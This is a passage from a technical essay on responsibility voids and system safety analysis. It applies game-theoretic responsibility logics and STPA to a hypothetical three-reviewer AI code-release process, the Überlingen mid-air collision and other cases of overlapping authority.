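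The theorem that a two-outcome procedure has no gap exactly when it is an elected dictatorship also becomes weaker when agents have incomplete knowledge. Naumov and Tao call an agent an epistemic dictator at a state if it knows how to force each of the two outcomes. A procedure has no gap if every course of events passes through a state with an epistemic dictator, but the converse fails. They construct a procedure that has no gap even though some courses never reach such a state.

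They prove that every course in a gap-free procedure must reach an agent that knows how to force one outcome and has a strategy for the other, even if it does not know that strategy. This weaker condition does not guarantee that a procedure is gap-free. Suppose Bob may also withdraw from the election before he draws a straw. He then knows how to lose, and one of the straws would make him win. But if he loses, nobody is responsible, because neither he nor Alice knew how to ensure that he won.

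How the theorem applies to the single reviewer depends on how the analyst labels the outcomes. The reviewer is an epistemic dictator over whether a change goes live, because it knows how to release or block it, but not over whether harm occurs. An analyst who labels the outcomes "released" and "blocked" will therefore find no gap, even when the reviewer is only guessing whether the change is harmful.

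All these definitions require a guarantee, so under them a reviewer who catches 99% of destructive changes counts the same as one who catches none. *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) adds probability to a logic of strategic power, time and knowledge, which lets an analyst describe a group's responsibility for taking a risk. To apply this logic to the reviewers, the company would also have to estimate how often each kind of mistake occurs.

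### What ignorance costs in computation

In the backward pass, a program can settle each state by looking one move ahead. When an agent has to make the same move in linked states, the program may have to search through combinations of moves instead. Yazdanpanah and colleagues prove that checking whether a group is responsible for a course of events is Δ₂P-complete. Δ₂P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time if it can get instant answers to NP problems. Their method examines each state on the course and tests whether the group could have avoided the harm from there, and whether it still could without any one of its members.

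This result is consistent with the polynomial-time method of Baier and colleagues, which covers only finite games whose players forget nothing. Yazdanpanah and colleagues allow the system to return to earlier states, and their agents choose moves based only on what they currently observe.

Giving agents in such a system a full memory can make the problem much harder. *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (2020) cites a proof that checking formulas of alternating-time temporal logic is undecidable when agents have imperfect information and perfect recall, so no program can answer every case. Yazdanpanah and colleagues use this logic to state what groups can achieve. A void check needs less than the full logic because it considers one agent at a time. The analyst can replace each state with the set of states that the agent still considers possible, then run the ordinary backward pass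 on these sets. The number of sets may grow exponentially with the number of states.

In *STV*, Kurpiewski, Jamroga and Knapik (2019) present an experimental tool for such checks, which verifies what agents can achieve under imperfect information, and describe the problem as hard in theory and in practice. The single-reviewer case has two linked states and two moves, so an analyst can check it by hand. The difficulty matters when agents with different information act over many rounds.

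### Feedback that arrives too late

Complete and accurate feedback is useless if it arrives too late for the controller to act on it. Suppose the company lets the release manager cancel any approved change that appears in the hourly summary and is not yet live. An analyst might add a state after the second approval in which the manager either cancels the change or lets it through. That state is safe for the manager, so the check finds no void.

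However, the release takes at most five minutes and the next summary may be almost an hour away, so the analyst was wrong to assume that the release waits for the manager. Mohsen and Naumov's model has no clock, so the procedure stays in a state until whoever controls that state moves. If the analyst makes the manager the controller of the state after approval, the manager has unlimited time to act in the model.

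To represent the delay, the analyst should assign that state to the environment, which can either deliver the summary in time for the manager to cancel the change or release the change first. The second move leads to harm, so the backward pass marks the state as unsafe for the manager. The route on which two reviewers approve the change and the release comes first is then a responsibility void.

This model shows that the feedback may come too late, but not how much faster it would have to be. To find that out, the analyst needs to add a clock. If each change takes the full five minutes to go live, the analyst can divide the hour into twelve five-minute steps. Each state records how many steps remain until the next summary and whether a change is waiting. In eleven of the twelve steps, a newly approved change goes live before the manager reads the next summary. In the last step, the manager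 sees it in time but has less than five minutes to understand the summary and cancel the change.

The manager can guarantee prevention only if the longest wait for news, plus the time to read it and act, is shorter than the time until the harm becomes irreversible. With a wait of up to 60 minutes and ten minutes to react, the total is 70 minutes, but only five are available. Replacing the summary with an instant alert would remove the wait, but the ten-minute reaction would still be too slow. A fixed hold on every change would have to last more than 70 minutes. Keeping deleted records recoverable for a day would give the manager 24 hours after a deletion to prevent permanent loss, so a 70-minute response would be fast enough.

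A manager with a switch that freezes all releases could prevent deletions without any information about the releases, by leaving the switch on permanently. A check for deletions alone would therefore find no void, just as it finds none with a reviewer who rejects everything. If a delayed fix also counts as harm, the manager has to know what is waiting before deciding whether to freeze it, so the void returns.

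In STPA, the analyst sets a deadline for any command that would be unsafe if it came too late. For example, the brake computer must brake within a certain number of seconds after touchdown. Leveson and Thomas mention delays in sensors, communication, the controller's processing and actuators, and the analyst has to add up all these delays to see whether the controller can meet the deadline.

Time spent making feedback more reliable also counts against the deadline. The lander's rule of two consecutive readings could take up to 20 of the 50 milliseconds allowed after touchdown. In tests of the legs, false signals averaged up to 33 milliseconds, long enough to produce four "on" readings in a row. Filtering them out would have required five readings, which could take the whole 50 milliseconds after a real touchdown. The engineers therefore could not rely on longer confirmation alone and had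 to make the software discard signals from before the final 40 metres.

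## Unclear, overlapping and conflicting authority

A controller with the duty, the power and good information can still fail because someone else is also giving orders. Two controllers may act on the same process, or two superiors may give one controller incompatible orders. A related problem occurs when a controller has a duty but lacks the authority to carry it out. An analyst can tell these conditions apart by checking where the command arrows end in a control diagram. Each row of the table describes a separate variant of the three-reviewer case.

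| Condition | In the control diagram | In the three-reviewer case |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping control | Arrows from two controllers end at one process | The manager withdraws a destructive change, the coding agent proposes it again, and two reviewers put it back |
| Duty without authority | A controller has a responsibility but no arrow that would let it act | The company expects the manager to withdraw destructive changes, but the release service takes orders only from the reviewers |
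| Conflicting orders | Arrows from two superiors end at one controller | The head of security tells a reviewer to approve urgent fixes at once, and the head of data protection tells it to hold anything that touches customer records |

When control overlaps, the company has to decide whose command stands, for instance by keeping a withdrawn change out until the manager agrees to its return. When a duty comes without authority, the company has to add a command channel or give the duty to someone who already has one. A reviewer with conflicting orders cannot solve the problem alone, because following one order means disobeying the other. Its superiors have to agree which order comes first.

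Leveson, drawing on Leplat, argues that accidents are most likely where two or more controllers share a process or control neighbouring ones. She calls the shared processes overlap areas. One study of the steel industry found that 67% of technical incidents with material damage happened in areas where groups worked together, although these were a small part of all the work areas. Sharing may not have caused the incidents, since the jobs that need two groups may also be more dangerous.

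An Airbus A320 crash at Bangalore shows the danger of overlapping authority. During the approach, the pilot switched off his flight director, a display that guides steering, and assumed the copilot would do the same. With both off, the automatic throttle would have controlled the airspeed. The copilot left his on, so when the crew selected a lower altitude, the aircraft entered a different descent mode, which contributed to its crashing short of the runway.

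The usual problem in the boundary area between neighbouring processes is that nobody acts. At one steel plant, a signal that informed transport workers about the state of the blast furnace stayed broken because the furnace and transport departments were each waiting for the other to fix it. Nobody used the actual flight data tape to test the software of a rocket carrying a Milstar satellite, because each testing group assumed that another had done so. The tape was wrong and the satellite was lost. Leveson cites a suggestion that the risk grows with the number of management levels between the workers and their nearest common manager, because communication becomes harder.

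Sommerville adds that duplicated responsibility does little harm if both holders interpret it the same way, since it only wastes effort. It becomes dangerous when they interpret it differently and one relies on information the other produced.

He defines an authority as whoever can decide whether someone has properly carried out a responsibility and who takes over if the holder can't. The authority is tied to the responsibility, so it may not be the holder's manager. In a hospital, for example, nurses may answer to the records manager for keeping patient records up to date, but report to a nursing manager who cares more about treatment. A nurse who follows the nursing manager's priorities may let the records go out of date. The nurse has everything needed for the task except an agreed order of priorities, unlike the department head who must cut costs without control of staffing.

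### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board died. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders and radio traffic.

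Both aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet under the control of the Zurich centre. The air traffic controller and TCAS, an on-board collision avoidance system, were both supposed to keep them apart. TCAS tracks nearby aircraft, first warning the crew of traffic and then, if the danger grows, issuing a "resolution advisory" to climb or descend.

| Seconds before the collision | Instruction or warning | What the crews did |
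|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic | The Tupolev's crew has been discussing the other aircraft for over a minute and a half |
| 43 | The controller orders the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | The Tupolev's captain tells the pilot flying to descend |
| 36 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend | The Tupolev starts down, and the Boeing follows about two seconds later |
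| 29 | The controller repeats his order | The Tupolev's crew acknowledges it and then descends faster |
| 22 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster | The Boeing does so |
| 13 | | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent to Zurich |
| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster | The Tupolev keeps descending |
| 0 | | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. Three seconds after the advisory, the copilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb, and the captain replied, referring to the controller, "He is guiding us down". The pilot flying then pulled back on the control column, which stopped the descent from steepening. One second later the controller repeated his order, and the pilot soon pushed the column forward again. The controller also told the crew that the traffic was at their two o'clock, ahead on the right, when it was on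 their left.

Authority inside the cockpit was not entirely clear either. The airline's documents named the pilot in the left seat as commander, while the Russian aviation ministry's documents named the instructor in the right seat. BFU concluded that the instructor was in command. The copilot, who twice called out the advisory to climb, had no official function on the flight. BFU does not list any of this among the causes.

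The investigation report lists as immediate causes that the controller noticed the conflict too late to ensure the required separation and that the Tupolev's crew descended against the TCAS advisory. It also found underlying organisational problems. The air navigation company had for years tolerated one controller working alone at quiet times of night while the other rested. Regulators, the manufacturer and airlines had issued incomplete and partly contradictory rules for TCAS. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, ambiguous rules from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) had led national regulators and equipment makers to interpret differently how pilots should react.

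The accident therefore combines overlapping control with conflicting orders. The controller and TCAS both acted to keep the same two aircraft apart, and one crew received opposite instructions from them. Leveson observes that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had followed the same source, whichever it was. If both had followed TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. If both had followed the controller, the Tupolev would have descended while the Boeing stayed level, since he had given the Boeing no new order. In either case, the aircraft would by then have passed closer than the rules allowed.

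Sommerville calls this arrangement divided responsibility, in which one party has a duty in some circumstances and another has it in others. For instance, a junior doctor on night duty treats patients until a case exceeds the doctor's competence, and then a senior colleague takes over. An outside authority sets the limits, but the people involved have to interpret them. At Überlingen, the controller was responsible for separation in ordinary flight and TCAS was there for emergencies, but the rules did not make clear to everyone that the controller's role ended where that of TCAS began. Sommerville warns that sharing responsibility becomes harder when the parties belong to different organisations, because their contract may leave gaps that are discovered only after a failure.

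The remedy was a rule about which authority takes priority. According to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, a page on a pilot's website, ICAO now agrees that crews should follow TCAS advisories when they conflict with air traffic control instructions.

### Two sources for one flight path

Designers can sometimes remove an overlap before they build a system. Fleming and Leveson applied STECA to the plan for Trajectory-Based Operations, which let air traffic controllers negotiate an aircraft's path with its crew and with the airline's operations centre. An aircraft could therefore receive an approved path from the controllers or, in some cases, from its own airline. Fleming and Leveson drew the negotiations as arrows and could see from the diagram that two parties had the power to command one aircraft.

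Fleming and Leveson suggest that changing the control structure may be simpler and more effective than adding requirements to keep the two negotiations consistent. The operations centre could stop negotiating with the controllers about a flight from some fixed time around its departure. It would then have no authority over aircraft in the air and would only exchange information about them. Alternatively, the centre could keep its authority, provided that it and the controllers never issue commands to the same crew at the same time.

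Giving up the centre's authority is the safer choice, because it leaves only one source of paths. The rule against simultaneous commands must also specify whether a new command cancels the earlier one, because an order stays in force after the conversation ends. The controller at Überlingen began speaking seven seconds before TCAS advised a climb, so making the two take turns would have helped little.

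The aircraft at Überlingen needed both TCAS and the ground controller, since TCAS is useful only if it can act when the ground controller has missed something. When a design needs two such controllers, the crew must know which one prevails, and the other must learn that it has been overridden. To address the second point, one STECA requirement is that a crew intending to leave its agreed path must tell the air traffic controller and explain why. At Überlingen, the first such report came 13 seconds before the collision.

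### Is it better to have several responsible agents?

Naumov and Tao (2025) argue in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* that having two parties in control of one hazard is usually a fault. They define diffusion of responsibility as a situation in which at least two agents could each have guaranteed a different outcome. If two self-driving cars collide and either could have avoided it, the developers and owners of each car can blame the other side. Jiang and Naumov add the bystander effect, in which several people see something going wrong and each leaves it to the others to intervene. The steel plant's broken signal and the untested data tape resemble that effect.

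Lawmaking in the United States is a simple example of diffusion of responsibility. If Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure, because the President could have signed it and Congress could have overridden the veto. Under the Articles of Confederation, which preceded the Constitution, there was no President to veto a bill, which avoided diffusion but made Congress a dictator.

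Naumov and Tao prove that two agents who move in turn, each seeing the earlier moves, can avoid diffusion only if one of them is a dictator. The reason is short when the possible outcomes are Yes and No:

1. In such a game, either agent 1 can guarantee Yes or agent 2 can guarantee No.
2. For the same reason, either agent 1 can guarantee No or agent 2 can guarantee Yes.
3. If one agent has both guarantees, it is a dictator.
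4. Otherwise, both agents can guarantee the same outcome. Whenever the opposite outcome occurs, both are responsible for it, which is diffusion.

With more than two agents, every procedure of this kind without diffusion is an elected dictatorship and therefore has no voids either. But an elected dictatorship can still have diffusion. For example, Congress can force a bill through or kill it, yet two parties are responsible for the vetoed bill. The theorem does not cover simultaneous votes. A majority vote on paper ballots has no dictator, and it has no diffusion only because nobody is responsible for the result.

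The order of moves can decide whether a harm has no responsible agent, one or several. In an example from Jiang and Naumov, a dance team of Ann, Bob and Charles must send a woman and a man in costumes of the same colour. If they choose without consulting each other, none of them can rule out disqualification, so none is responsible for it. If Ann chooses first, both men can match her, so both are responsible when neither does. If the men choose first, Ann can match either of them and is the only one responsible. Jiang and Naumov also prove that, for a procedure described by a logical formula, checking for exactly one responsible agent per harm is Π2-complete, one level easier than the Π3-complete check for voids alone.

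Mohsen and Naumov start from the same definition of responsibility but want more responsible agents, as protection against a single error or rogue program. They show the advantage with a two-agent version of their six-factory example, in which a lake's fish die only after four loads. One agent directs the first three factories and the other the last three. If either agent sends its three loads to three different lakes, the other can add at most two loads to any lake, for a total of at most three. Each agent can therefore save the fish without knowing or trusting the other's plan.

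For the three reviewers, the two views lead to opposite choices. The table counts the voting sequences that release a destructive change.

| Rule | Nobody responsible | One reviewer responsible | Two or more responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, votes together | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority, votes in turn | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Any reviewer can veto | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One reviewer decides alone | 0 | 1 | 0 |

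A company that wants to avoid diffusion of responsibility would let one reviewer decide, while one that wants oversight would give all three a veto. Three vetoes add protection if each reviewer examines every change as if the others might miss something, but they add much less if each reviewer skims because two others will look. Neither theorem establishes which is more likely, but the company could test it by planting a destructive change and comparing how thoroughly reviewers check when they work alone and in threes.

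Braham and van Hees identify a different drawback, which they call fragmentation, where different people may be responsible for different features of the same outcome. Suppose a hiring committee must choose between Ben and Alice, who both work on social choice theory, and Charlie, an econometrician. The chair breaks a tie by voting for Ben. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for the department hiring a social choice theorist, since a vote for Charlie would have made that less likely, but not for it hiring a man. The member who voted for Charlie is responsible for it hiring a man, but not for it hiring a social choice theorist. Only the chair is responsible for both.

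In diffusion, by contrast, several agents are responsible for the same thing. Braham and van Hees prove that, for a large class of procedures, a procedure without a dictator can rule out voids only if it allows fragmentation. The theorem uses their lenient test of responsibility, so it does not carry over directly to voids under the guarantee test. It still matters to a designer who cares about several features of an outcome, because requiring one party to be responsible for all of them may amount to requiring a dictator.

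There are good reasons to accept fragmentation, since it matches responsibility to what each person did, and the chair, who had the most power, is responsible for the most. Braham and van Hees nonetheless think it should be avoided in some settings. Fragmentation does not arise in a void check that counts only one harm, because the check considers a single feature of the outcome.

### What the collision shows about counting

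To run a void check on Überlingen, suppose the controller moves first and either separates the aircraft in good time or does not. If he does not, TCAS issues its advisories, the Boeing descends as advised, and the Tupolev's crew chooses whether to climb or descend. Suppose also that the crews obey an order when it is the only one they have.

In this model, a collision requires two mistakes, because either the controller could have prevented it by acting earlier or the Tupolev's crew by climbing. The check therefore finds no responsibility void and even reports 2-oversight, although the model describes the system that produced the accident.

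The check misses the problem because an order does not change which moves are available to the crew, who could climb whether or not the controller had told them to descend. The backward pass establishes what the crew could do, but the captain's difficulty was knowing whom to obey.

Adding the crew's limited knowledge to the model helps only partly. Climbing was safe if the Boeing descended or stayed level, but not if it climbed too. The Tupolev's crew could therefore guarantee safety only if it could count on the Boeing's crew to follow TCAS. The contradictory rules did not justify that confidence, as a clear priority rule would have. If the analyst concludes that the Tupolev's crew could not guarantee safety, the number of responsible parties falls from two to one. There is still no void, because the controller could have acted earlier.

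On their own, the two crews would face much the same coordination problem as the friends in Braham and van Hees's example who forgot to agree on a meeting place, except that the crews need to choose different actions. TCAS solves that problem by giving them opposite advisories, but the controller's order reintroduced it.

The collision weakens the case for k-oversight but does not refute it. Adding a second safeguard was sensible, because the controller was late. But the controller's order and the TCAS advisories that followed would each have prevented the collision alone, and together they failed. The agents that direct the six factories cannot fail this way, because each agent's plan works whatever the other does. The controller and TCAS could only instruct pilots, and each one's plan worked only if the pilots did not act on the other's. Analysts should therefore count only the safeguards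 that still work while the others are acting.

The diffusion argument explains the accident no better. A bystander effect would have left everyone waiting, but the controller and both crews acted within seconds. ICAO's remedy resembles an elected dictatorship, since crews follow the controller until TCAS issues an advisory, then follow the advisory. But the new rule doesn't change the number of responsible parties, because if a controller again noticed a conflict too late and a crew again disobeyed TCAS, both could still have prevented the collision. Neither the diffusion test nor the oversight test can detect that the rule resolved the conflict in authority.

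The case supports fragmentation best. The BFU's task is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and it attributed different defects to the controller, the Tupolev's crew, the air navigation company and the makers of the TCAS rules, each needing its own correction. If the investigators had looked for a single responsible party, they might have blamed the crew and left the night staffing and the contradictory rules unchanged.

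### Extending STPA to coordination

STPA-Coordination extends STPA with questions about how controllers work together. It goes back to K. E. Johnson's 2017 MIT thesis, *Systems-Theoretic Safety Analyses Extended for Coordination*. The analyst looks for unsafe commands under nine elements of coordination, including authority, communication, predictability and common understanding.

*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a course that certifies people to operate groups of drones. The researchers work at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, which runs the programme. The course takes five days, including one in a simulator and two and a half of real flying. Two operators share up to three drones. A mission operator assigns tasks and watches what the drones find, while a vehicle operator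 handles launch, landing and batteries, and they swap roles during the training. The researchers used voice logs, system messages and instructors' notes. They focused on two practice sessions held on one day in February 2024, one of them cut short by strong gusts.

They found coordination problems under all nine elements. Operators sometimes misjudged whether a message was an order or a colleague's suggestion, especially while swapping roles, which delayed tasks and left them with different expectations. During flights with several drones, frequent automatic alerts caused operators to miss some cues or respond late. Operators were also unsure which sensor the drones would prioritize and whether a task would continue, although the drones' fallback procedures worked reliably when the radio link dropped or a battery ran low.

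Stensrud and colleagues propose that the control screen show each task's status and who has the authority to give each command. They also recommend practising these situations in training. They claim that the method gave more complete results than informal analysis could, and that its recommendations directly improved clarity about authority. But they did not have a second team analyse the same sessions informally, and they give no measurements from before and after any change. The study is better evidence that confusion about authority occurs in a small, trained team than that this method is the best way to find such confusion.

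The three reviewers could easily confuse orders with suggestions. For example, one reviewer might reject a change and add the comment "do not release this". The reviewer may mean it as an order, but the other two have no reason to treat a colleague's comment as binding, and the release service counts only votes. An analyst who examined each reviewer's commands separately would record a correct rejection, and would have to check the comment's authority as well to find that it had none.

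## Turning a control diagram into a model that can be checked

The control diagram doesn't show the vote-counting rule that makes the release service ignore the reviewer's comment. Majority voting and a veto for every reviewer produce the same diagram, with three reviewers sending votes to one service. Yet for a destructive change, the majority rule fails a void check and the veto passes it. The two designs differ only in the service's list of responsibilities, which requires two approvals under majority voting and three under the veto.

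A control diagram does not contain enough information to run a void check. It shows who can command what, but not the order in which commands and feedback occur, the states the system can be in, or which commands lead from one state to another. A feedback arrow shows that information reaches a controller, but not which situations would look the same to that controller. The diagram also does not specify what happens when several commands reach one process, as when two reviewers approve and a third rejects. The later steps of STPA supply some of the missing information, including the variables in process models and the contexts in which control actions are unsafe, but analysts write it in ordinary language that a program cannot search.

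### Tables of contexts

Thomas's doctoral thesis, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (2013), defines unsafe control actions in a form that a program can generate. Each one is written as (SC, T, CA, Co), which stands for the controller, type, command and context, where T is "provided" or "not provided". For an automatic train door, one example is (door controller, provided, open doors, train is moving). A context is a combination of conditions, each giving a value to a different variable. Extra columns in a command's table record whether the command would be hazardous if it came too early or too late. Stopping a command that lasts, such as opening the doors, counts as a separate command with its own table.

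The analyst supplies the hazards, the controllers and their commands, the variables that matter to the hazards, and the values each variable can take. A program then generates every combination. Engineers delete the harmless ones, which Thomas calls a trimming exercise because they never have to add any. A program could do the trimming too if it had a complete and accurate model of how every component behaves, but such models rarely exist early in a design.

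The train door has three hazards: the doors close on a person, they open when the train is moving or not in a station, or people cannot get out in an emergency. Thomas uses four variables with two values each to determine when it is hazardous not to open the doors. Merging rows that differ only in irrelevant variables reduces the sixteen possible contexts to six rows.

| Train | Emergency | Position | Doorway | Hazardous not to open? |
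|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | No | At the platform | Clear | No |
| Stopped | No | Away from the platform | Clear | No |
| Stopped | No | At the platform | Person in it | Yes |
| Stopped | No | Away from the platform | Person in it | No |
| Stopped | Yes | Either | Either | Yes |
| Moving | Either | Either | Either | No |

Some of these answers are judgements. Keeping the doors shut at a platform only inconveniences passengers, so it would count as hazardous if the analyst had listed inconvenience as a loss. The fourth row assumes that a person trapped in the door away from a platform is safer staying there until staff arrive than falling out.

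A program can derive requirements from the completed tables. The controller must not give a command in any context where giving it causes a hazard, and must give it wherever withholding it causes one. If both are true in the same context, no rule can satisfy both requirements, and the program reports the context to the engineers. Thomas treats such a context as a fundamental design flaw if giving and withholding the command cause the same hazard, and as a conflict between safety goals if the hazards differ. If the engineers have ranked the hazards, they can let the program choose the less serious one, but Thomas thinks the best solutions usually change the design.

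Thomas's largest example is a valve on the steam line of a nuclear reactor. Closing it contains a leak but also removes a way of cooling the reactor. The four variables are a ruptured tube in the steam generator, a leak in the feedwater pipe, a leak in the steam line, and whether backup cooling is adequate. The table marks closing the valve as hazardous in all eight contexts where backup cooling is inadequate. The final requirement still calls for closing it in six of them, because the analysis resolved the conflicts before generating the requirement. Thomas asks plant experts to review the assumptions behind it. In those six contexts, the generated requirement reflects an engineering judgement and is not evidence that the judgement is correct.

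Tables grow quickly as variables are added, so Thomas keeps them small by grouping values. "Emergency" covers fire, smoke and toxic gas, and a train's speed becomes "moving" or "stopped". The values must still cover every possibility. Describing a door only as open or closed, for example, leaves out a partly open door. For bigger tables, engineers can write a few general rules, and a program applies them to each row and reports any rows that no rule covers or where two rules conflict. Thomas reports filling tables with hundreds of rows this way.

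He and his colleagues also applied the approach to a proton therapy machine, spacecraft and air traffic procedures. He reports that they found safety requirements that had never come up in normal development. Like most evidence for STPA, this report comes from the method's developers.

### What the conflict check finds in the reviewers' case

Checking for the four types of unsafe control action did not show the analyst that a reviewer's options may all lead to the same outcome. Thomas's conflict check does show this if the context includes the other reviewers' votes. The table shows what happens to a destructive change when the last of the three reviewers votes.

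| Votes of the other two | Majority: last reviewer approves | Majority: last reviewer rejects | Veto: last reviewer approves | Veto: last reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both approve | Live | Live | Live | Not live |
| One approves, one rejects | Live | Not live | Not live | Not live |
| Both reject | Not live | Not live | Not live | Not live |

Under majority rule, the change goes live in the top row whatever the last reviewer does, so the program would report a design flaw. Under the veto rule, the last reviewer has a safe vote in every row.

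The analyst could easily miss this, because Thomas derives the variables from the hazards. H-1 concerns only what the live product is running, so someone has to add the votes from the reviewers' process models. If nobody does, the program generates every combination of the remaining variables and reports no flaw.

A reported context is also not a void by itself, because it concerns one controller at one moment. Suppose a change needs two approvals, including one from the first reviewer. If the first two reviewers approve, the last reviewer again has no safe vote, and the program reports the same flaw. But there is no void, because the first reviewer could have stopped the change by acting alone.

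### Verifying a constraint and checking for a void

In *A System-Theoretic Safety Engineering Approach for Software-Intensive Systems*, Abdulkhaleq moves from requirements to software. He notes that safety engineers usually carry out STPA separately from the developers who write the code. His method, STPA SwISs, turns STPA results into formulas in linear temporal logic. The train door's constraint, for example, could be written G(moving → ¬open), where G means "at all times", → means "if, then" and ¬ means "not".

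The analyst still performs the STPA analysis and builds a model of the software's safe behaviour from the control diagram and the process model. Algorithms generate unsafe scenarios from the process model's variables and translate the resulting constraints into formulas. The algorithms also convert the behavioural model into the input language of NuSMV, a model checker, which searches a model's possible behaviour for violations of a formula. They then generate test cases for the finished software. Abdulkhaleq built an open-source tool, XSTAMPP, to support these steps.

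He tried the method on a simulator of a cruise control that keeps its distance from the car in front, and then on a similar system for a new BMW model. At the car supplier Continental, he used the formulas to evaluate the architecture of a fully automated vehicle.

This kind of model checking tests whether a particular controller design keeps a constraint. The design fixes what each controller does in each situation, and the program searches for a run in which the constraint fails. A void check leaves the controllers' choices open and tests what each agent could have guaranteed, so the same reviewers can pass either test and fail the other.

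| | Every reviewer's program rejects all destructive changes | Every reviewer's program approves anything that passes the test run |
|---|---|---|
| **Majority rule** | Constraint holds; void check fails | Constraint fails; void check fails |
| **Veto rule** | Constraint holds; void check passes | Constraint fails; void check passes |

The right-hand column assumes the empty test table, where a deletion passes the test run. Whether the constraint is verified depends only on the column, and the result of the void check depends only on the row.

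For a cruise control, verifying the constraint is the more useful test because the software will do what its code specifies. But the company can't write down in advance how its AI reviewers will vote on each change. If an analyst invents a rule for them, such as "rejects all destructive changes", the model checker proves only that the system is safe when the reviewers make no mistakes, and the company wanted three reviewers because it expects mistakes.

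An analyst can do part of a void check with an ordinary model checker by fixing one reviewer's behaviour and leaving the other votes free. If the first reviewer always rejects destructive changes, SC-1 holds under the veto rule whatever the others do, which proves that there is no void for this harm. Under majority rule, SC-1 fails. But even if SC-1 fails when each reviewer is fixed in turn, this does not prove a void, because a reviewer may gain the power to stop the change only after others have voted. The analyst needs the backward pass over the whole game to determine whether there is a void.

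### Formal models of duty

An analyst can also write Fleming and Leveson's three questions about an early design as logical conditions. The first condition begins by requiring that every hazard have a controller with the duty to prevent it.

A program could test these conditions by searching complete lists of duties, commands and effects. The analyst first has to extract those lists from a planning document written in ordinary prose, as Fleming and Leveson did for Trajectory-Based Operations, and this extraction is most of the work. Thomas extends his conflict check to ordinary functions, so that it reports any command that a function requires and a hazard forbids.

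The condition on duties is easy to confuse with 1-oversight, but three reviewers voting by majority satisfy it and still leave voids.

*Formalised Responsibility Modelling for Automated Socio-Technical Systems Analysis* (Simpson, 2017), a University of Glasgow thesis, makes diagrams like Sommerville's precise enough for a program to analyse. A model contains responsibilities, actors and resources. Simpson distinguishes an actor who holds a responsibility, and so answers for it, from an actor whose activity the responsibility requires. For instance, a British government minister holds a department's responsibilities, but the department needs its senior civil servant to function. A small constraint language lets the modeller specify that a responsibility needs several actors or resources together, any one of them, or a first choice with a fallback.

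Simpson's toolkit, RESME, runs five analyses.

| Analysis | What it reports |
|---|---|
| Overload | Actors required for more responsibilities than a set limit, initially four |
| Unassignment | Responsibilities that require no actor, and resources that nothing produces |
| Reliance | The other actors on whom an actor's responsibilities depend |
| Criticality | How many responsibilities would fail without a given actor, resource or responsibility |
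| Discharge | Whether each responsibility can be carried out under its stated conditions |

Simpson counts eight kinds of vulnerability in Sommerville's work and covers six of them. The modeller still has to look for the other two, duplicated responsibilities and responsibilities their holders do not know about, because the structure of a model does not directly represent either. Like STPA, the toolkit cannot detect a responsibility that is missing from the model.

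Under majority rule, at least two of the three reviewers must reject a destructive change to block it. In Simpson's language, the condition is (R1 & R2) || (R1 & R3) || (R2 & R3), where || means "or". The toolkit lets the modeller disable an actor and see which responsibilities fail. If the modeller disables one reviewer, the other two can still block the change, so the arrangement looks robust. If the modeller disables any two, the remaining reviewer cannot block it. Under the veto rule, the condition is R1 || R2 || R3, so one reviewer is enough. The modeller can therefore expose the ability gap by disabling all actors except one, and repeating this for each actor.

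This works here because the worst another reviewer can do is fail to reject. In Simpson's models an actor is either available or not, so the modeller cannot represent an actor who makes things worse by acting, as the controller at Überlingen did. The models also have no exact timing. A responsibility counts as discharged if someone eventually completes it within whatever period suits the problem, so the toolkit alone would not show that an hourly summary comes too late for a five-minute release.

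Simpson applied the method to the emergency plan for the Hunterston nuclear power station and compared the result with an earlier responsibility model. He also modelled TCAS, the collision avoidance system involved at Überlingen, and asked experts in the field to evaluate the model. In a third study, seven people built their own models.

### A recipe for the translation

None of these methods produces a game that an analyst can check for voids, but an analyst who has done STPA already has most of the material needed to build one.

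| In STPA | In the game | In the three-reviewer case |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Harmful end states | A destructive change is live |
| Control action | Move | Approve or reject |
| Feedback | Which states an agent can tell apart | The code, the test results and the votes so far |
| Controller | Agent, or a fixed rule | The reviewers choose, and the release service follows a rule |
| Timing | Order of moves | Votes, then release within five minutes, then the hourly summary |

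Thomas's variables supply the states. The change is either destructive or not, it is either live or not, and each reviewer has approved, rejected or not yet voted, which gives 108 combinations. If the reviewers vote in a fixed order and the service applies its rule immediately, the system can reach only 30 of them. For example, it cannot reach a state where the change is live without any approvals. A table of contexts does not show which states are reachable, because that depends on the moves and the service's rule.

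Each line of the recipe involves a choice that can change the verdict.

**Hazard or loss.** The analyst can treat either H-1, a destructive change going live, or L-1, the permanent loss of records, as the harm. With H-1, the game ends at release, so the model leaves out the manager's power to withdraw the change afterward. With L-1, the game continues after release. If the manager can restore deleted records for a day, the void check fails with H-1 and passes with L-1, although the company and its safeguards are the same. L-1 is the better choice for judging the whole system, and H-1 for judging whether the reviews work.

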